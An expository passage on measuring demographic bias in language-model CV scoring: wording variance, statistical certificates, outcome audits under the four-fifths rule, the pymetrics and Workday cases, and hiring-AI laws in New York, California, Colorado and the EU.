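Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always answers "true" if that chance was above one half and always answers "false" otherwise. Repeated answers to the same question now agree, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, and a deployer has another reason not to, because it needs results for the temperature it will use.

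### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Kishore illustrates the difference between repeats and rewordings with simulated grades for 120 learners' written requests. Three imaginary models grade each request five times under each of four versions of the instructions. When a model grades repeatedly under the same version, its grades agree almost perfectly, at about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement.

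The generalizability coefficient measures how well scores separate the requests once prompts and models count as sources of error. With $\sigma_p^2$ for the real variation between requests and $\sigma_\delta^2$ for the error that changes their order, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

A single grade has a coefficient of 0.74. Repeating it five times raises the coefficient only to 0.78, whereas using four grades from two prompts and two models raises it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method rather than estimate values for any real model. A deployer that has already chosen its model would not count variation between models as error and would average over prompts alone.

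Kishore also made the imaginary models grade longer requests higher than human graders do, and none of the checks of reliability or agreement with humans detects this bias. Similarly, a model that marks applicants down for career breaks under every wording would have a very small $\sigma_w$. Sampling wordings makes the estimate of a gap more precise, but it can't reveal a gap that the test doesn't measure.

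### How much wording matters in practice

For a paired test with $N$ CVs, the variance of the measured gap has four parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{cw}^2}{WN}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{WNR}.$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is how much the gap varies between CVs, $\sigma_{cw}^2$ is how much particular wordings suit particular CVs, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise in a single comparison. Adding CVs shrinks every term except the first. Suppose the gap is 3 points under the tested wording and zero on average over all wordings. With 100 CVs, the margin of error might be 8 points, so the interval would include the true average. With 10,000 CVs, the margin would be 0.8 points, and the tester would confidently report a gap that the system does not have on average.

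Messing observed this effect when language models judged 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals worked reasonably well for 100 matches, but for 2,000 matches they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Much of the error came from the choice of judge, so the fall to 78% can't be attributed to wording alone.

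In two other tests, wording made little difference. On a safety benchmark, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. However, another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same prompts. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

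Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit before finishing. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A missing format instruction can therefore affect results more than all the ordinary rewording in a test.

None of these experiments measured a demographic gap, and they give no standard value for $\sigma_w$. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the conditions expected to vary in deployment. The hospital group could run ten wordings on 30 CVs. If the gap hardly changes between wordings, the group can spend the rest of its budget on more CVs.

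The source of the wordings also limits the result. Parziale and colleagues found that their automatic prompt generator ran out of meaningfully new vocabulary within 12 prompts in half the cases they tried. The twentieth wording from one generator may add little, so a deployer should also ask several employees to write the instruction in their own words.

### Five ways to ask for agreement

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on sampling prompts for bias tests. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 statements about stereotypes. The main experiment used 401 prompt templates and produced 641,600 responses. A smaller experiment asked the models whether they agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?"

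In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the choice changed at least once across the five wordings. A change is more likely among five answers than among two or three, and some changes are sampling noise. Gan and colleagues therefore took 320 of the combinations and compared three wordings with three identical requests. The choice changed in an average of 10.5% of these combinations under the three wordings and in 6.3% under the identical requests, even though the temperature was zero.

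The difference of about 4 points is uncertain. Its plausible range is −0.5 to 9.0 points when the analysis accounts for each model supplying 40 of the 320 combinations. Treating the combinations as independent would narrow the range to 1.0 to 7.5. Individual models ranged from 8 points fewer changes under rewording to 15 points more. Rewording probably affects some of these models, but eight are too few to estimate its effect on models in general.

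Every model's score also changed with the wording. Across the five questions, the share of statements on which a model chose the stereotype varied by 5 points for the steadiest model and by 14 points for the least steady, Llama 3 70B.

The models' ranking was mostly stable. Under four of the wordings, it almost matched the ranking from all five combined, with Kendall's $\tau$ between 0.93 and 0.98. Under the fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", $\tau$ was 0.71 and no model moved more than two places.

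Changing the task reordered the models more than rewording did. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, modelled on existing benchmarks, and the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models reversed at least once. Five of those nine reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 chose the stereotype 7 points less often than Llama 3 70B in questions like those of BBQ, but 24 points more often when the models had to pick the more natural of two sentences. The difference between rewording and changing the task is slightly exaggerated, because they compared each wording with a combined ranking that included it, but compared the tasks with one another.

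*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that the task had an even larger effect. Models were given scenarios in which someone could benefit, with no information about who deserved it. When Llama 3.1 70B considered one person at a time, it treated women and men almost identically. When it had to choose between a woman and a man, its preference for the woman was 0.77 on a scale where 1 means choosing her every time. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant one, as in the German dialect experiment, but a deployed system that ranks applicants may force the same kind of choice.

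They also report that step-by-step reasoning made models' preferences in these choices both more stable across rephrasings and more biased, so such stability is not evidence of fairness.

### Spreading the same budget more widely

Gan and colleagues then asked how accurately a small test could reproduce the result of the full experiment. Their reference was each model's average over 360 templates, which covered 18 conditions such as the task, the role assigned to the model or the emotional tone of the prompt. They simulated 10,000 small tests of each of three designs, with 200 responses per model.

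| Design | Average error, in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Equal weight to each of the 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

The one-template design includes every statement, so its error comes entirely from the choice of template. In one of every 40 draws, the average error was over 51 points. Spreading the responses over more conditions reduced the error steadily, to 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine.

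The third design is a stratified sample, which covers every condition. It was hardly more accurate than random sampling and ranked the models slightly worse. A deployer with a long list of realistic prompts can therefore sample from it at random. Stratification is more useful when a rare condition matters, because a random sample might miss it.

The 10.63-point error reflects differences in task, role and tone between the templates, as well as wording. The hospital group has already settled its task, role and tone, so its error from using one wording is probably smaller. The reference is an average over the same 18 conditions that the stratified sample covers, and Gan and colleagues weighted them equally rather than by real use. A deployer will meet conditions that its test left out, so it should expect an error larger than 1.75 points.

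### How a statistical certificate works

A certificate gives a range for the probability that a system behaves acceptably on a random prompt from a specified population. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMCert-B, the first framework to produce such certificates for differences in how language models respond to demographic groups.

The tester first defines a distribution of prompt sets, a procedure that can generate new sets at random as often as needed. The prompts in each set are identical except for the group, such as one version about a man and one about a woman. The model answers each prompt separately, and a program called a bias detector compares the answers and labels the set biased or unbiased. The tester repeats this with independent draws and calculates a range from the number of unbiased sets. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and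 colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining such distributions and sampling independently from them.

The calculation uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. If $k$ of $n$ sets are unbiased, the 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^i(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^i(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

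The lower bound $p_L$ is the probability at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper bound is the probability at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare. (When all the sets are unbiased, the upper bound is simply 1.)

If all 50 sets are unbiased, the first equation reduces to $p_L^{50}=0.025$, which gives a lower bound of about 0.93. The tester can then be 95% confident that at least 93% of the sets in the distribution are unbiased, but can't conclude that all of them are. If 45 of the 50 are unbiased, the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.97.

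The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails here because the standard error after 50 unbiased sets is zero, which gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that the familiar formula's intervals are unreliable in small samples, while Bayesian intervals and another standard method, the Wilson interval, remain reliable. The Clopper-Pearson method's 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

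The same equation gives the number of unbiased sets needed for a stronger claim, if none is biased.

| Lower bound on the unbiased share | Sets needed, all unbiased |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36 |
| 95% | 72 |
| 99% | 368 |
| 99.9% | 3,688 |

One biased set in 50 lowers the bound from 93% to 89%. Even with a bound of 93%, decisions for up to 140 of the hospital group's 2,000 applicants (7%) could depend on the applicant's sex.

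### What the first certificates found

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 50 draws per certificate. One set of certificates covered gender bias in 250 prompts about professions. On the mildest distribution, each model's average interval ran from about 0.92 or 0.93 to 1.00. Since 0.93 is the highest lower bound possible with 50 draws, the detector must have found almost no bias. If a model had been unbiased only 97% of the time on each prompt, its lower bounds would have averaged about 0.88.

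Results were very different on one of the adversarial distributions. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave unbiased answers to 99.2% of the original profession prompts, but its average interval on this distribution was 0.60 to 0.83. For GPT-4, the figures were 99.8% and 0.80 to 0.96.

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that tests on fixed prompts give an optimistic picture. This is true if the deployed system will receive hostile prompts, as a public chatbot will. But both results can be correct, because they describe different inputs. The drop under hostile prompts is not evidence that ordinary rewording would have the same effect.

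### Why a fixed list gives no guarantee

Suppose the hospital group's instruction has 1,000 acceptable wordings and the tester always uses the same 50. A model could treat men and women equally under those 50 and unequally under the other 950, and still pass every time. If the tester instead drew 50 wordings at random for each test, that model would have practically no chance of passing. Even a model that was fair under 93% of the wordings would pass only 2.7% of the time.

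A clean result on randomly drawn wordings is informative because an unfair system would probably have failed. With a fixed list of 50 wordings, the chance of passing depends only on those 50, so a claim about other wordings needs a further assumption, such as that the model reacts similarly to similar sentences. That assumption may well be reasonable for small edits, since many models changed little under paraphrase, but the test does not establish it.

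A random sample becomes a fixed list once the tester publishes or reuses it, because developers can train on it or adjust the system until it passes. People can also choose wordings after seeing the results. Messing estimates the advantage this gives them as the expected maximum of several random scores multiplied by the size of the error. In the invented example with a standard deviation of 10 points, a vendor who tried 20 wordings once each and reported only the most favourable would make the gap look about 19 points better than its average.

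Fixed lists are still useful for checking whether a model update has changed the gap. For this, the hospital group should run the same prompts on both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. Miller recommends this for any comparison of two models, because differences in question difficulty partly cancel out.

### Limits of the guarantee

A certificate covers only the distribution that the tester chose. One based on paraphrases in standard English gives no assurance about letters written in African American English. Even a valid certificate may be of little use if the weights are unrealistic, for example if 80% of the draws are short summaries but 80% of real CVs are long. A certificate also applies only to the model version tested, and the repeated audit of start-up funding decisions found different behaviour a year later under the same model name.

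The certificate depends on the detector used to identify bias. The detector that Chaudhary and colleagues used for professions agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases. Suppose a detector catches only three-quarters of biased sets and flags none of the 50 sets sampled. It could still flag up to 7.1% of all sets, so the true share of biased sets could be as high as about 9.5%, and the lower bound on the share of unbiased sets would fall from 0.93 to about 0.91. Refusals also counted as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible certificate.

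For the hospital group, the simplest detector checks whether Thomas and Laura get the same interview decision. Like the flip rate, it doesn't record which candidate was favored, so the tester should report the signed gap alongside the certificate.

Related prompts can provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the tester combines five wordings with ten CVs each and finds no bias in the 50 resulting pairs. If bias depends mainly on the wording, the test contains little more than five independent observations, and the lower bound for five out of five is only 0.48. Drawing a new wording and a new CV for every pair avoids this problem.

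When a test has to reuse material, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. For each group $c$ of related items, the tester subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the differences to get a total $D_c$. With $n$ items in all, the clustered standard error is approximately

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The totals are large when items in the same group tend to be above or below average together, and small when the differences within a group cancel out. The correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which most closely resembles a set of paraphrases because it asks the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages.

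An average can also hide a group or a wording with poor results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that average accuracy can mask instability, and recommends reporting a stricter measure of reliability alongside the average over paraphrases. A fairness test could similarly report the average gap, the worst gap, and the share of CVs for which changing the name doesn't change the decision under any wording. Adding wordings can lower that share but never raise it, so it means little unless the tester also reports how many wordings were used.

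Suppose two of the hospital group's 50 sets concern applicants who use a screen reader, and the model treats them unfairly both times. With 48 unbiased sets out of 50, the interval is 0.86 to 0.995, although the model may be unfair to every such applicant. A separate certificate for each characteristic would reveal this, but each one needs its own sample. With eight characteristics, the tester also has to make each certificate stricter to stay 95% confident in all of them at once. Testing 50 sets per characteristic requires 400 sets, and if all 50 sets for a characteristic were unbiased, its lower bound would be 0.89 instead of 0.93.

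## Evidence from systems in use and the audits that laws require

A certificate estimates how a system would treat prompts from a chosen population. After a year of use, the hospital group can also look at what its system did. It has a record of every applicant, score and interview, based on real CVs, the instruction the personnel department used and the model version it ran, so the tester doesn't have to guess which wordings matter.

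Unlike a paired test, outcome records can't by themselves isolate the cause of a gap, because the men and women in them sent different CVs. The records also cover only the wording in use, so they can't show how a new instruction would affect outcomes.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors usually summarise outcome records with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that passes and $s_h$ the share of the most selected group, the ratio is

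$$r_g=\frac{s_g}{s_h}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to justify an investigation. Suppose the hospital group's 2,000 applicants are 800 men and 1,200 women, and it interviews 320 of the men (40%) and 360 of the women (30%). The ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which fails the rule.

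A ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck when few people apply, so auditors also test for statistical significance. With $n_g$ and $n_h$ for the sizes of the two groups and $\hat p$ for their combined pass rate, the statistic

$$z=\frac{s_h-s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_h}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

has to reach 1.96. The hospital group's value is 4.6. For a single vacancy with 20 men, 30 women and the same pass rates, it would be only 0.7, and the same ratio of 0.75 would be weak evidence of anything.

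The rule is more lenient when a system accepts most people. If it accepts 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is 0.83 and the system passes, although it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

A yearly average can also hide the effect of a new wording. Suppose men pass 40% of the time all year. Women pass 40% of the time until July, when the personnel department rewrites the instruction, and 28% of the time afterwards. If equal numbers of women apply in each half, the ratio for the year is 0.34/0.40, or 0.85, which passes, while the ratio for the second half is 0.70. The auditor can find this only if the hospital group recorded which instruction produced each score. Even then, different people applied in the second half, so the group would have to score the same CVs under both instructions to establish that the rewrite caused the drop.

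### Four million applications to 156 employers

The largest study of outcome records from automated hiring covers a single vendor, pymetrics. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored 0.5 or more received a "recommend". The study is useful here for what it shows about audits, but it provides no direct evidence on wording because none of the algorithms was a language model and there was no prompt.

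Across all applications combined, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested the 1,746 positions this way, they found adverse impact in many of them.

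| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

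In those positions, the 11,513 missing recommendations came from 39,986 applications, so Black applicants' recommendation rate averaged about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. This somewhat overstates the typical gap, because the highest rate among several groups is often partly due to luck. Chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because the researchers corrected for testing many positions and the same procedure found adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5% of positions.

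Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same team, illustrates the effect of pooling positions with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. When the positions are pooled, the two patterns cancel out. Adverse impact against White applicants was so rare, though, that pooling probably shrank the large gaps more by averaging them with many small ones than by cancelling them with opposite gaps. The summary also states that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system "discriminated against their racial group". The 26% is a share of applications, not applicants, and the paper explains that adverse impact alone doesn't establish unlawful discrimination.

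The study had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so it can't show whether better-qualified people lost out or whether a fairer algorithm would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers don't know what employers did with each recommendation, though they think applicants who weren't recommended were very likely rejected.

The vendor had tried to prevent this result by adjusting each model to avoid adverse impact before release, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had done so for seven models. A model can pass when tested on a sample of people and still produce a large gap among those who apply. The hospital group would face the same problem if it tested its scorer on last year's CVs and then advertised in a new region.

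### The same people rejected everywhere

Some applicants also applied to several employers that used the same vendor. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position had rejected the average of 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more accurate comparison using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected everywhere than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

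They contrast this with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where the rejections were consistent with companies deciding independently. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that never shared a vendor. Shared software is clearly the cause only where employers used the same model, and the study found 42 models used by more than one employer.

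An audit of one employer can't detect the harm that occurs when many employers reject the same applicants. If ten hospital groups used the same language model with similar instructions, all ten could reject the same people even if each had an acceptable impact ratio.

### Real requests under different names

Tests can also combine real inputs with a controlled change. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request when only the user's name differed. ChatGPT can get the name from its stored memory or the user's settings. GPT-4o made most of the comparisons so that people didn't have to read private conversations.

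The study found no difference in the overall quality of answers between groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about one answer in 1,000 on average, and in up to about one in 100 for the worst combinations of model and task. In one example, an older model asked to suggest projects for "ECE" gave early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user named William.

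This design largely avoids the problem of a fixed list of prompts, because users wrote the requests in their own words. But it changed only names, and the dialect studies show that such a test can miss a much larger effect of style. The 2024 models are also several generations old, and giving advice in a chat is a different task from scoring a CV.

Developers also publish fairness results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, included scores on BBQ. A deployer can't tell from a single score how much results vary across answer formats, and for some models they varied widely on age.

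### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare outcome rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and leaves out age and disability. It also doesn't require prompt tests or mention robustness to changes in the input.

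For a tool that produces scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That median can differ from the cut-off the employer uses. The hospital group interviews applicants who score 4 or 5. If the median score is 3, the audit counts those same applicants, but if the median is 4, it counts only those who score 5. In the Texas teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied, moving the cut-off from 4 to 5 changed which racial groups passed more often.

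Bommasani and colleagues point out that a vendor can give an auditor data from several employers, and that the city's example calculation appears to merge all of it. Pymetrics, with pooled ratios of 0.90 and above, would have looked fine in an audit that merged the data this way. The researchers recommend calculating the ratio for each position.

Enforcement has been another weakness. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But when the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, it found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found only one. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to their tool.

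California's employment rules, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require outcome rates or prompt tests, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. The rules don't mention rewording, but an applicant's lawyer could argue that a test in one wording was too narrow, which gives employers some reason to test more than one.

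The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions that apply from January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and businesses generally have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. A hiring tool can be exempt if it works for its purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer relying on the exemption would need some evidence that its tool meets that condition.

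### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, as well as the duty of reasonable care. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires disclosure. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to describe the technology's role, and the person can ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The act exempts many healthcare organisations, but not when they hire, so it would cover the hospital group's CV scorer if the group recruited in Colorado.

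The act doesn't require outcome rates or prompt tests, and it doesn't address robustness to changed inputs. Two of its provisions would still help a tester. Developers must notify deployers of updates likely to change a system's output in ways that matter for its intended use, which would be a natural time to repeat a paired test. Deployers must keep records for three years, and the act mentions version numbers and change logs as examples. It doesn't mention the wording of instructions, although a new instruction can change the output just as a new model can.

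Colorado's rules are still in draft, and the state's attorney general has set a hearing on them for October 26, 2026 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise is not binding.

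The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers, usually the developers or vendors, must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. A deployer, such as a hospital group, that turns a general-purpose model into a CV scorer may also count as a provider. The Act does not prescribe outcome rates by group or paired tests.

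The Act does require providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a rule on changed inputs. But the Act doesn't specify whether a reworded instruction counts as an inconsistency. A system's average scores could also stay steady when instructions are reworded while the gap between groups changes.

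The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Employers can find the date now in force in the consolidated text.

| Law | Outcome rates by group | Prompt tests | Robustness to changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Required every year | Not required | No mention |
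| California, employment rules | Not required | Not required, but bias testing counts as evidence | No mention |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Not required | Not required | No mention |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Required in general terms |

A deployer can therefore comply with any of the three American laws without rewording a prompt, but compliance doesn't protect it from a discrimination claim. Under Colorado's act, neither complying with the act nor having used an automated system is a defence to a breach of other laws. Mills reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026.

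### The Workday case

The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows how hard it can be to get usable outcome records. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that the plaintiff alleges Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims in the case in June 2026.

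The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, and the current dispute is about who can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. A hearing on both filings is set for March 9, 2027.

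Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. Its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and their recruiters make the decisions. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

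Workday argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need the pass rates of all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

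A paired test could show whether a feature reacts to a graduation date from the 1980s, but not which of the 15,000 people the feature had scored. Each customer configures the software, so the tester would also have to repeat the test under many configurations, much as a language model's deployer has to test its own instruction.

### One hiring system, two audits

An outcome audit and a paired test of the same system can each miss a fault. Suppose the hospital group has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the women are slightly better qualified. The model marks some women down because of their names and also penalises career gaps, which are more common among the women.

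| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would get an interview without either fault | 400 | 480 |
| Lose it because of their name | 0 | 40 |
| Lose it because of a career gap | 10 | 50 |
| Get an interview | 390 | 390 |

The impact ratio is exactly 1 because the women's better qualifications offset both faults, so an outcome audit detects no problem. A paired test that gives every woman's CV a man's name identifies the 40 women who lost an interview because of their names. It misses the 50 with career gaps because changing the name leaves the gap on the CV.

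To find those, the tester has to give the model each CV with and without the career gap. The hospital group would then have to decide whether a gap is a good enough reason to reject a payroll clerk. If the women had been no better qualified than the men, the outcome audit would have flagged a problem, because 310 women and 390 men would have got interviews, a ratio of 0.79. But it would not have shown how much of the difference came from names and how much from career gaps.

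Each method can also detect faults that the other misses. If the model penalises CVs that mention a screen reader, outcome records will rarely reveal it, because few applicants mention one and employers seldom record disability, but a tester can add the detail to 200 CVs in an afternoon. If recruiters ignore the model's high scores for older applicants, a paired test of the model will not detect it, but records of who got an interview could. Both methods miss people who never applied because the job advert put them off.

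A paired test can also find a fault before the system rejects anyone, whereas outcome records show it only after it has affected real applicants.

The hospital group could combine the two by rerunning the year's real CVs from its logs, each with the instruction and model version that originally scored it, and changing only the name. Bommasani and colleagues used stored game results in a similar way. Because pymetrics' algorithms always give the same score for the same game play, they could calculate how 939 applicants would have fared under 495 models, and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. A language model's replies vary, so the hospital group would have to run each CV several times, and do so before the developer withdraws the model version.
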